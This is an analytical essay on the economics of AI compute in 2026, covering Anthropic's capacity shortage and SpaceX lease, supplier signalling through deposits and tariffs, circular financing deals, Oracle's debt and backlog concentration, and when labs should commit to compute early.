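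Cursor, which makes a code editor, specialised by training its own coding model, Composer 2.5. Even for this narrow product, it needed another company's large data centre, so it rented tens of thousands of chips from xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, which is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX has since signed a merger agreement with Cursor, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Other companies have stopped competing to build the most advanced models. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up 01.AI, founded by the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training very large models and turned to applications and smaller models. A leading lab can also drop a single product. OpenAI shelved its video generator Sora partly to free compute, according to Ojha in *The Compute Crunch*.

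### Anthropic's shortage

Anthropic bought less compute than some of its competitors because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought a lab that bought too much could go bankrupt if demand came a year late. But demand came early, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April 2026, much faster than anyone could build data centres.

Anthropic had to ration its compute by capping usage during peak hours, and paying customers ran into limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. Ojha puts Anthropic's uptime at about 99%, which means around seven hours of outages a month. Ojha gives the standard for internet services as 99.99%, which would mean about four minutes a month.

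OpenAI responded to the peak-hour caps by announcing that it would double its own limits. This resembles Dixit's model, where a firm that has already paid for its capacity can serve extra customers cheaply and has a strong incentive to try to win its rival's.

OpenAI also used its capacity as a selling point. In early April it told investors that it had outpaced Anthropic by "rapidly and consistently" adding capacity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). It planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and expected Anthropic to have seven or eight by the end of 2027. Because those dates are about three years apart, the comparison may overstate OpenAI's lead.

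A few days later an internal memo by Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, leaked to the press. Dresser called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic misstep", as Ojha quotes it, and wrote that customers were already noticing slower and less reliable service. The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products* reports that she also thought Anthropic's focus on coding could become a weakness as AI spread to other kinds of work, and that she accused the company of overstating its annual revenue rate by about $8 billion.

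Ojha suspects that such flattering leaks are marketing. The shortage was real, but Anthropic wasn't losing. According to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), it had just announced a higher revenue rate than OpenAI's roughly $25 billion. If Dresser was right about the $8 billion, Anthropic's comparable rate was about $22 billion, still close to OpenAI's. Anthropic had reached that rate by doing well in the market Dresser considered too narrow. InterCapital cites surveys in which Anthropic had 42–54% of businesses' AI coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI.

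### From caution to Colossus

Anthropic had begun buying much more compute before the memo leaked. It signed its contract with Google in March, and Google and Broadcom are to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027. In April it signed an agreement with the cloud company CoreWeave and the Amazon contract for up to five gigawatts. Companies rarely negotiate a ten-year, $100 billion contract in a few weeks, so the memo probably didn't cause the Amazon deal. A simpler explanation is that customers were running into Anthropic's limits.

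Most of this capacity was still a long way off. Amazon was due to deliver nearly one gigawatt by the end of 2026, and the capacity from Google and Broadcom would start only in 2027, according to VKTR. SpaceX already had chips running, and on 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that this would give Anthropic more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month".

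Anthropic eased its rationing the same day. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it announced it was doubling the five-hour limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for most paying customers. It also stopped lowering individual subscribers' limits at peak hours and let developers send more requests to its models.

The announcement didn't mention a price. SpaceX disclosed the price of $1.25 billion a month and the 90-day exit two weeks later, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic confirmed the monthly price, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Cape Fear Advisors reports that by June the agreements covered about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2, so the monthly price works out to about $5.27 per chip per hour.

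SpaceX's later filings attribute 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion, to an unnamed "Customer B". Bloomberg's source identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Stanciuc. The amount also closely matches the $5.0 billion of short-term compute that Anthropic told its investors it had bought that quarter.

The extra chips let Anthropic serve more customers, but it still had to persuade them to choose its models. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers weak by Anthropic's standards. He thinks this was mainly because its models had become less attractive compared with OpenAI's.

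### Why SpaceX didn't keep the chips to itself

SpaceX agreed to supply computing capacity to its rival Anthropic, which was short of it, even though Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier in 2026. SpaceX had chips to spare. Musk wrote that the company had already moved its own training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, and SpaceX described the deal to investors as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity".

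An xAI executive had also told staff that the lab was using its chips at an "embarrassingly low" 11%, compared with an industry average of 35–45%. The industry average suggests that the 11% is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the software achieved. If so, xAI was getting much less out of its chips than other labs could, but it doesn't mean that 89% of them were idle.

SpaceX would have given up $15 billion a year in rent if it had withheld Colossus 1 and the other chips it rented to Anthropic. If Anthropic had lost $30 billion of sales a year without those chips, SpaceX's own model, Grok, would have had to capture half of those sales just to replace the rent, before paying for the computing to serve them. Customers tired of Anthropic's limits seem more likely to have gone to OpenAI, which was raising its own limits, than to Grok.

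The argument that companies will use compute to exclude rivals is weaker when the market has more than two firms. With two firms, the one that withholds capacity gets all the customers its rival loses. With four or five, it bears the whole cost of withholding while its other competitors get much of the benefit. If OpenAI had owned Colossus 1, it might have refused to lease it to Anthropic, because it could have expected to win many more of Anthropic's customers. The lease is good evidence that a lab with a weaker product and spare chips will sell capacity to a rival, but not that a market leader would.

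SpaceX also had a more immediate reason to want a large tenant, since it was about to go public. Musk promised never to stop competing in AI and said SpaceX could take back the capacity it had leased out at Colossus 1 if it needed to, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026). Anthropic is helping to pay for data centres that SpaceX can use to compete with it. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports those figures for SpaceX's AI business in the third quarter. If Customer B is Anthropic, its payments were two-thirds of that revenue and equal to about 30% of the capital expenditure.

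### Whether followers are falling behind

If large commitments shut out companies that can't afford them, those companies' models should be falling further behind. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, are a useful test because most of the best ones come from Chinese companies with less access to advanced chips than the leading American labs. Grogan argued in March 2026 that these models had already reached the frontier, and that spending heavily on training therefore gives a lab no lasting advantage.

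That slightly overstates how close they are. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated a larger gap in cybersecurity, six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), published a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both estimates leave out any stronger models that the leading labs have not released. A three-month gap also means a bigger difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly.

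Distillation makes the lag hard to interpret. A developer that distils trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so benefits from compute that somebody else paid for. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. An unnamed US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors. If the official is right, the three-month lag mostly shows how fast followers can copy. Followers could stay close behind the leaders by distilling but would struggle to pass them, and they might fall back if the leaders found a way to prevent it.

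American limits on chip exports would leave Chinese labs with less compute even if no American company had ever signed a long-term contract, so the limits may explain some of their lag behind American labs. A simple comparison of American and Chinese models can't separate the effect of these limits from that of American companies' compute commitments, or show how much distillation offsets both.

Followers in the United States don't face export limits. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of compute, yet Raschka estimates that its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind, twice as far as Moonshot's. Amazon designed Ergo to be fast and cheap, so it may not be the best the company could do. Still, a great deal of compute isn't enough to put a company at the frontier.

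Large commitments might hurt followers' ability to serve customers more than their ability to train models. In April 2026, Anthropic couldn't serve everyone who wanted its models, and a benchmark wouldn't have revealed that. An open-weight developer can partly avoid this problem by letting other companies run its model on their own chips, but then those companies collect much of the revenue. So far, large commitments don't seem to have kept followers from building good models. It is harder to tell whether they have kept followers from making money, and data on market shares and customers turned away would help more with that question than benchmark scores.

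### Matching, or meeting the same demand

The largest AI companies appear to be expanding as their rivals expand. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta raised their combined spending plans during 2026, and OpenAI raised its target between February and July, after Anthropic had signed its largest cloud contracts. In the concentrated chemical industries that Lieberman studied, established firms tended to do the opposite, cutting back when another established firm expanded.

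But the companies may all be responding to their customers rather than to one another. By Ojha's figures, the text that developers process through OpenAI's models rose from about 6 billion to 15 billion tokens (fragments of words) per minute in around five months. The price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose 48% in about two months. With demand growing this fast, each company would have had good reason to build more even without knowing its rivals' plans.

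Budgets can rise together even when each company is spending less than it would if its rivals had not expanded. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm makes half a unit less for every extra unit its rival makes, and both make 20 units. Suppose demand grows, so that the price is 150 minus total output instead of 120 minus total output. Both firms now make 30 units. Each would have made 35 if its rival had stayed at 20, but someone who saw only that both firms' output had risen might think they were matching each other.

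To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a change in one company's capacity that was unrelated to demand, such as one caused by late deliveries like those that made Microsoft lower its 2026 forecast in October. If Microsoft's rivals then ordered more than their own customers' demand would explain, they were treating Microsoft's capacity as a substitute for theirs. If they ordered less, they had probably been building partly to keep up with Microsoft. The delay would have to affect Microsoft alone, since a general shortage would constrain its rivals too.

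The researchers would need each company's new orders by month, along with its prices, waiting lists and chip utilization. Quarterly capital expenditure is a poor substitute because it includes payments for equipment the company ordered long before.

Researchers could also look at how rivals respond when contracts become public. Anthropic published a full account of its three big cloud contracts on 26 October, months after signing them. This changed what rivals knew about Anthropic without changing demand for AI. If rivals changed their orders soon afterwards, and nothing else explained it, they were probably reacting to the contracts. But the big cloud companies were also reporting their quarterly results around then, so investors and managers had plenty of other news to react to.

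Internal planning documents like those in the DuPont case would be the most direct evidence. Dresser's memo shows that OpenAI watched Anthropic's capacity closely, but it is about how to win business customers and doesn't explain how OpenAI decided how much to build.

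## What suppliers, lenders and shareholders infer

A factory that makes electrical transformers or cooling systems lasts for decades, but an AI company's order may be filled within a year or two. If no more orders follow, the factory's owner bears the loss, so suppliers expand only when they believe demand will last. Their customers know more about future demand, but a customer who wants plenty of cheap supply has a reason to exaggerate that demand.

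*The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, Cahn's essay for the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes this problem as it stood when Nvidia's H100 was the main AI chip. Large technology companies told Sequoia they were trying to buy all the generators and cooling systems that manufacturers could make. The manufacturers could hardly believe the orders and hesitated to double their capacity because they feared having too much later. To persuade them, the cloud companies promised to buy many years of supply in advance.

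Other suppliers protected themselves differently. Cahn expected TSMC to keep building less capacity than chip designers asked for, since it has many customers and little competition. Data-centre developers started construction only after a tenant had signed a 15- or 20-year lease, and they set the rent so that the lease alone would cover the cost of the building.

### Cheap talk and deposits

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and binds nobody. A forecast of future orders is usually cheap talk, because a customer with weak prospects can give the same forecast as one with strong prospects. A costly signal is an action that is too expensive for a customer with weak prospects to copy. Michael Spence made this argument about education in 1973, reasoning that employers can learn something from a degree if able students find it easier to earn one.

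Suppose a supplier is considering a $100 million factory for one customer. If the customer turns out to need the parts, the supplier earns $150 million before the cost of the factory, and the customer gains $60 million. Otherwise neither earns anything. Half of all customers are confident and have a 90% chance of needing the parts. The other half are doubtful and have a 30% chance, but they also claim to be confident. The supplier can't tell them apart, so it expects a 60% chance of a sale. That is worth $90 million on average, which is less than the factory costs, so the supplier doesn't build it.

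The supplier could instead ask for a $30 million deposit, which it would count towards the price if the customer buys and keep if the customer doesn't. The table shows what each type of customer can expect to gain by signing.

| | Confident customer | Doubtful customer |
|---|---|---|
| No deposit | $54 million | $18 million |
| $30 million deposit | $51 million | −$3 million |
| $30 million deposit and a $5 million gift for signing | $56 million | $2 million |

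With the deposit alone, only confident customers sign. The supplier can then build the factory and expect a $38 million profit, even though the deposit covers less than a third of the cost. The deposits that SK hynix takes on its memory contracts can work the same way.

If the customer instead guarantees the full $100 million whatever happens, the supplier only has to judge whether the customer will be able to pay, not how strong demand will be.

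### AEP Ohio's shrinking queue

AEP Ohio applied the same idea to electricity with a payment rule for data centres, under which requests for power fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, reports that 50 customers were in the queue before the rule took effect, and that their requests came to about three times the peak demand of all the utility's existing customers. AEP Ohio would have had to build transmission lines to serve them, and its other customers would have paid for any lines that went unused. It had stopped signing up new data centres in central Ohio in 2023 while it worked out what to do.

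In July 2025 the state regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered the rule, a special tariff for data centres, to protect other customers from these costs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had backed a rival settlement. The law firm Vorys summarises the terms in *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio’s Data Center*. A data centre that adds more than 25 megawatts must pay each month for up to 85% of the capacity in its contract, even if it uses less. The previous figure was 65%. The contract covers a build-up period of up to four years and at least eight years after that. The customer can't leave until five years after the build-up, and must then pay three years of minimum charges to do so. Customers without strong credit ratings and plenty of cash must also post collateral.

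Developers had to pass through two steps to keep their place, and more than half of the requested power dropped out at each.

| Stage | What the developer had to do | Power still requested |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tariff | Ask | Over 30 gigawatts |
| September 2025 | Pay $10,000–100,000 for a study | 13.0 gigawatts |
| February 2026 | Sign a contract on the new terms | 5.6 gigawatts |

A $100,000 fee is trivial for anyone about to build a large data centre, so the developers who left at the first step probably had duplicate or speculative requests, or had looked ahead to the contract terms.

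The second drop is harder to interpret. In a November 2025 letter, sent between the two steps, AEP Ohio (2025) told developers that none of the 13 gigawatts could have power before about the end of 2031, and that a third of it might have to wait until 2033. A developer with a real customer for 2028 would have had good reason to go elsewhere, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the tariff. The letter also shows a supplier waiting for commitments before it expands. AEP Ohio needed signed contracts before the regional grid operator, PJM, would start planning the second of two major transmission upgrades.

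The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes the starting figure too. It argues that the 30 gigawatts was always speculative and that AEP never used it for planning, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), and it has challenged the tariff in the state's Supreme Court. In September 2025 AEP (2025), the utility's parent company, multiplied the 13.0 gigawatts in the study requests by the 85% minimum payment and gave PJM a forecast of 11.1 gigawatts. The manufacturers said AEP was overstating demand by at least 3.3 gigawatts, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*.

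By February the manufacturers seemed right, because developers had signed for only half the forecast. A minimum payment makes a signed contract firmer, but it doesn't indicate how many unsigned requests will become contracts. Then in October 2026 AEP reported a contract for a single 10.4-gigawatt data centre in Ohio (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). AEP now plans to invest $100 billion over five years, partly to serve data centres.

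SB Energy, the developer of the 10.4-gigawatt site, has tiny yearly revenue compared with what AI labs have promised to pay it. A long contract with such a company is good evidence of demand only if the company has posted enough collateral or has a tenant that can pay.

### AMD's shares for OpenAI's orders

A costly signal loses some of its force if the supplier helps to pay for it. This happens in circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. AMD made an unusual deal of this kind with OpenAI in October 2025. It works as follows:

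1. OpenAI agrees to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several generations, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026.
2. AMD gives OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. That is about a tenth of the company, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs* reports.
3. OpenAI earns the first batch of shares when the first gigawatt is installed, and further batches as its purchases rise to six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, the highest of them $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones.
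4. If the orders convince investors that AMD can compete with Nvidia, AMD's share price rises and the warrant becomes more valuable.
5. OpenAI can then sell shares and use the money to pay for chips.

At $600 a share, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because their stake in the company would shrink by about 9%.

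Circular financing can inflate a supplier's revenue, as its critics often say, but American accounting rules limit the effect for AMD. They make a company deduct the value of shares it gives to a customer from the revenue it reports. The deduction uses the shares' value on the day of the grant, so it doesn't include any later rise in the share price.

The criticism is stronger when a supplier buys shares in its customer. Grogan argues that Amazon's investments in Anthropic came back to Amazon as cloud revenue, while the price Amazon paid became the minimum for the next investors. By February 2026, Amazon valued its $8 billion investment at $60.6 billion, based partly on its own assumptions.

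Later events have weakened this argument. Outside investors bought Anthropic's shares in its November offering at a price that made Amazon's stake worth far more than $60.6 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter sales were also well above its compute bill, so its customers' money could have covered all of it. Nvidia's $30 billion stake in OpenAI is small compared with Nvidia's sales, which *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) puts at $81.6 billion in a single quarter. If OpenAI spent the entire $30 billion on Nvidia's chips within a year, that would be about 9% of Nvidia's annual revenue at that rate.

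Supporters say these deals share risk sensibly. AMD described the warrant as a way to "align strategic interests". According to The Decoder, OpenAI had never used AMD's chips on a large scale, and AMD had struggled with its software and networking. Someone had to bear the cost and risk of making OpenAI's systems work on AMD's chips. The warrant compensates OpenAI for this through what is in effect a volume discount paid in shares. OpenAI receives the shares only if it installs the chips, so AMD gives up nothing if the orders never come.

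The discount makes the order weaker evidence of demand. In the deposit example, a $5 million gift for signing is enough to make doubtful customers sign too, and the supplier then loses $3 million on average if it builds. AMD limits this problem by rewarding purchases instead of signatures. But a memory maker deciding how much to produce for AMD's chips should still consider that OpenAI might have ordered fewer chips at full price.

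A third concern is that such deals link the companies' failures. If OpenAI's sales fell short of expectations, it would buy fewer chips, and AMD's revenue and share price would probably fall. That would make the share-price targets harder to reach, so OpenAI could lose its discount just when it was short of cash. All three claims can be true of the same deal. Linked failures do the most damage when the supplier has also lent the buyer money.

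Around 2000, telecoms equipment makers lent new network operators the money to buy their products. In 1998 the American manufacturer Lucent agreed to lend one operator, Winstar, up to $2 billion. When Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost a large customer and much of the money it had lent. AMD has made no such loan to OpenAI. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, which OpenAI doesn't have to repay, so Nvidia's stake can't push it into default either. Broadcom's agreement to accept Anthropic's notes instead of rent is closer to Lucent's loan.

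### Oracle and its largest customer

In September 2025 Oracle reported revenue and profit slightly below Wall Street's forecasts, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years*. Its shares still rose about 36% the next day, as investors focused on its backlog, which Oracle said had grown 359% in a year to $455 billion. Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?* notes that management now expected $144 billion of yearly cloud infrastructure revenue by fiscal 2030, far above what analysts had forecast.

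Most of the increase came from OpenAI, which had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing over five years. Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE*, calls the contract one of the most scrutinised in the industry. It averages $60 billion a year, nearly as much as Oracle's revenue of $67.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. Moody's warned of the risks within days but did not change Oracle's rating, according to Reuters' *Moody's flags risk in Oracle's $300 billion of recently signed AI contracts* (2025). By mid-December, Oracle's shares had lost the whole gain.

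Oracle had to build the data centres before OpenAI would pay to use them. It spent $55.7 billion on capital expenditure in fiscal 2026, $23.7 billion more than its operations brought in. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity that year (Oracle, 2026). By the end of May it owed $129.5 billion, about 4.3 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. That ratio is below one at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, according to Euronext. Oracle had also signed about $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

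S&P Global Ratings lowered Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk, on 9 July 2026. According to PPC Land, S&P had expected Oracle to spend $60 billion in fiscal 2027, but Oracle now planned to spend $90–95 billion. S&P raised its forecast of Oracle's cash shortfall from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion and admitted that it had underestimated how much the AI business would cost.

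S&P also worried about OpenAI, which accounted for roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe rent on the data centres and might have to find new tenants on worse terms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare capacity for their own products, 董 explains in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*, but Oracle has much less internal demand. Some funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so another downgrade would force them to sell Oracle's.

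Bond investors were already more pessimistic than S&P and priced Oracle's debt closer to junk, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. Power suppliers were also asking about Oracle's credit. A few weeks before the downgrade, Oracle had sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data centres, Wisconsin Watch (2026) reports.

Oracle has since shifted some of the risk to its customers. By June, customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts. Oracle received $11.4 billion of such prepayments in the quarter to the end of August (Oracle, 2026). Without them, its cash shortfall for the quarter would have been $16.8 billion instead of $5.4 billion. A customer that has already bought the chips loses more by leaving, so these contracts are better evidence of demand than a promise to pay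 later. But Oracle began to report such contracts some months after the original $300 billion OpenAI contract, so they probably do little to secure it.

Oracle's statements about its own funding have been less firm. In June it said it didn't expect to issue more debt in 2026, but in November it raised $20 billion by selling debt and shares. With the $20 billion of shares it had sold over the summer, that brought the total to the roughly $40 billion it had planned to raise in the fiscal year.

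On 20 November, one minute after the market closed, Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It was counting on the money it had raised and on credit from its suppliers (vendor financing). It said any further talks with suppliers were optional, and that any media reports saying otherwise would be wrong. Its shares rose by as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

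The announcement alone did not bind Oracle, but its completed sales of debt and shares are good evidence that it can build what it promised. The sales don't make OpenAI any more able to pay for it, and Oracle would now have more debt to repay if OpenAI defaulted. Investors can check Oracle's progress against its forecast of positive free cash flow from the second half of fiscal 2028. S&P has said it could lower Oracle's rating again if it no longer expects Oracle to reach that point by fiscal 2029.

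### Two labs behind four backlogs

Other cloud companies depend on the same few customers, though less heavily. Only some publish the share of their backlog that comes from one lab, so the table combines their disclosures with estimates from the labs' contracts.

| Supplier | Backlog | Largest known lab customer | Approximate share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $638 billion, May 2026 | OpenAI | 50% | S&P |
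| Microsoft | $625 billion, December 2025 | OpenAI | 45% | Microsoft's disclosure to investors |
| Alphabet | $568 billion, September 2026 | Anthropic | 21% | Anthropic's minimum payment, divided by the backlog |
| Amazon's cloud business | About $580 billion, autumn 2026 | Anthropic | 19% | Sean's calculation from Anthropic's minimum payment |

The estimate for Alphabet could be too high because Google has already earned part of the minimum, or too low if the backlog also includes some of Anthropic's later chip purchases. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly a third of the $2.4 trillion in the table. The real share is probably higher, since Microsoft also sells to Anthropic and Amazon to OpenAI.

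Published trackers can make the concentration look worse than it is. Cape Fear Advisors' figure for Oracle, 9.9 times yearly revenue, is Oracle's entire August backlog of $664 billion, including all its other customers' contracts, divided by its fiscal 2026 revenue. OpenAI's $300 billion contract alone is about 4.5 times that revenue. S&P's estimate is more plausible, because half of $638 billion is $319 billion, close to the contract's reported value. OpenAI's share of the backlog has also fallen, from about two-thirds in September 2025 if the whole contract was included then.

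The four cloud companies reporting record backlogs are all relying largely on the sales forecasts of the same two labs. If those forecasts are wrong, all four backlogs will turn out to be too high at once. A generator maker that sees the backlogs might reasonably mistake them for independent judgments by four well-informed buyers that demand will last.

### How confidence funds itself, and how it fails

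Some of these forecasts may be partly self-fulfilling. OpenAI's contract raised Oracle's backlog, which helped Oracle raise money. Oracle needed money to build its campus in Abilene, Texas, where it says OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model. A better model brings OpenAI more customers and investors, which lets it sign more contracts. On this argument, a commitment that looks too large at signing may become affordable because others believed in it.

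Suppose ten lenders can each put $10 million into a data centre. If at least eight do, the developer finishes the building and pays each of them $11 million. If fewer do, work stops and each lender gets back only $4 million. A lender therefore makes money only if at least seven of the others also lend. To justify lending, it needs to believe there is at least an 86% chance of that, so fairly modest doubts about the other lenders can stop a sound project.

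Guarantees make lenders less dependent on one another. If a large company promised that each lender would get back at least $8 million, a 67% chance would be enough. Alphabet's rent guarantees can have this effect, and Cahn found that similar promises from big technology companies backed most of the debt for buying AI chips. Many lenders saw themselves as lending to those companies and paid little attention to the chips.

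Lenders' doubts about an AI company can also reduce the computing capacity available to it. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, had to cut a planned loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders found the shares hard to value, according to 董. OpenAI has delayed its stock-market listing, so lenders will have no public share price to use until 2027. If such doubts spread, OpenAI's suppliers would have to pay more to borrow and might build less, leaving OpenAI with less capacity to sell. Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley told Fortune (2026) that worries about Oracle's ability to pay would be an early sign of wider nervousness, which is why investors watch the price of insurance against an Oracle default.

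Confidence can't rescue a project that would lose money even when finished. If the completed data centre in the example paid each lender only $9 million, nobody should lend, however many others did. A guarantee would only move the loss to the guarantor. The process therefore ultimately depends on what businesses and consumers will pay for AI. S&P expects it could break down if those customers got poor returns and cut their spending, if labs stopped subsidising their prices, or if labs could no longer raise outside money.

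Cahn thought the big technology companies were sustaining the supply chain by taking on its risks, and that orders would collapse if they lost confidence. They have since become less able to absorb losses because their spending has outrun the cash they generate. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) says their growing use of joint ventures and guarantees makes their credit harder to assess. Its forecasts generally assume a turning point in 2028. Until then, OpenAI will need a great deal of outside money. If investors stopped providing it, Oracle would probably be the first large cloud company in trouble.

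## Committing early or waiting under uncertain demand

A company can avoid much of this danger by waiting to see what customers will pay before it orders more compute. In many industries, waiting yields information valuable enough to justify long delays. The big AI companies have nevertheless committed years ahead. Whether that is sensible depends largely on if any compute will be left for those who wait, and on what happens to a buyer that misjudges demand.

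### The value of waiting

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that a company should sometimes hold off on a project even if it expects the project to earn more than it costs, which is the textbook test for investing. If the company can't get its money back and could decide later with better information, investing now gives up the chance to learn first. That chance works like a financial option, because the company can go ahead if the news is good and walk away if it is bad. The company should therefore invest now only if it expects the project to earn enough to cover both its cost and the lost value of waiting.

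The extra margin can be large. In a standard case of their model, the interest rate is 4%, the project pays out 4% of its value each year, and that value typically swings by 20% a year. Under those conditions, the company should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a business deciding when to adopt AI. A business that deploys AI now earns money from today's models and learns from using them, but it also pays a sunk cost and benefits from only a fraction of later improvements. That fraction is higher if the business can easily swap models, so a flexible design weakens the case for waiting. Labs can keep similar flexibility in hardware, as Anthropic does by reserving data-centre space before it orders the chips. The paper's analysis leaves out rivals and limits on funding, which both matter a great deal for compute.

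### An order for 100 units or 300

Suppose a lab must order compute now for sales two years away. It will be able to sell either 100 units or 300, with equal odds. Each unit sold brings in 2.5 and needs one unit of compute, which costs 1 if the lab orders it early. Once the lab knows how much it can sell, it may be able to buy more compute at 1.6.

| Plan | Profit if demand is 100 | Profit if demand is 300 | Average |
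|---|---|---|---|
| Order 300 early | −50 | 450 | 200 |
| Order 100 early and stop there | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Order 100 early, then buy 200 more if needed | 150 | 330 | 240 |

The third plan is the best even though late compute costs 60% more, because the lab pays the higher price only when it has the customers. But the plan works only if someone still has 200 units to sell. If the chance of that is *p*, the plan earns 150 + 90*p* on average. When *p* is below about 56%, this is less than the 200 the lab would earn by ordering all 300 units early, so it should do that instead. It should also order all 300 early if late compute is certain to be available but costs more than 2 per unit.

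One lab's commitment can lead to another's. Suppose five labs are each deciding whether to order compute early or wait. A lab that waits has an 80% chance of finding capacity if none of the others has placed a large early order, and each such order lowers that chance by 10 percentage points. If all five wait, each expects to earn 222. But once three have ordered early, the other two have only a 50% chance of finding capacity later, so they do better to order early as well. Each of the five then earns 200, less than if all had waited, even though none of them wanted to hurt the others.

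Anthropic's experience in 2026 was close to the third plan, since it ordered cautiously and then bought extra compute at higher prices. According to Rijo, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute. Anthropic hasn't published the price difference, but if the short-term compute cost 13% more than a multi-year contract would have, the extra cost would equal the loss. Anthropic could buy that much at short notice largely because SpaceX had chips to spare, which a lab planning two years ahead couldn't have counted on.

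### When waiting means coming second

The five labs take supply from one another without meaning to. A firm may also deliberately move early to get ahead of a rival, which economists call pre-emption. Fudenberg and Tirole analysed this in a 1985 article about two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology that gets cheaper over time.

Suppose going first is worth 20 in year one, 50 in year two, 80 in year three and 100 in year four, while going second is always worth 50. A firm with no rival would wait for the 100. But if one of two firms plans to move in year four, the other would rather move in year three and earn 80 than come second. Expecting that, the first firm has a reason to move even earlier. The incentive to move earlier ends at year two, when going first is worth no more than going second. Both firms earn 50, and the threat of pre-emption eliminates the leader's potential gain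 from waiting.

Rivalry doesn't always push firms to commit early. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if going first brings only a small advantage, both firms may wait and adopt together later. Helen Weeds (2002) found that when two firms are choosing when to start competing research projects, one may rush ahead, or both may wait even longer than a single firm would, because each knows that starting would set off a race. Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort (2003) considered technologies that keep improving, where a firm that expects a better version soon has a reason to let its rival buy the current one.

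AI chips keep improving, and a lab that buys later gets more computing for its money. But the big companies raised their spending plans during 2026, so there is little sign of the mutual restraint in Weeds' second outcome. This doesn't rule out restraint, because the companies might otherwise have spent even more.

### A company with no rivals

Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* uses a thought experiment to argue that competition explains much of the hurry to invest. In it, one company controls all of AI and knows for certain that the technology will matter as much as the internet. The essay argues that this company would take its time, collecting some revenue first, seeing how well liquid cooling works, and building power plants in the right places. It wouldn't lock in several years of spending, because models and chips would change and its data centres would have to change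 with them.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google can't wait, according to the essay, because each has a cloud business to defend, and land, power and labour go to whoever buys them first. On this view, the dispute over capital expenditure is about how fast to build rather than how much to build in the end, so people who believe equally strongly in AI can still disagree.

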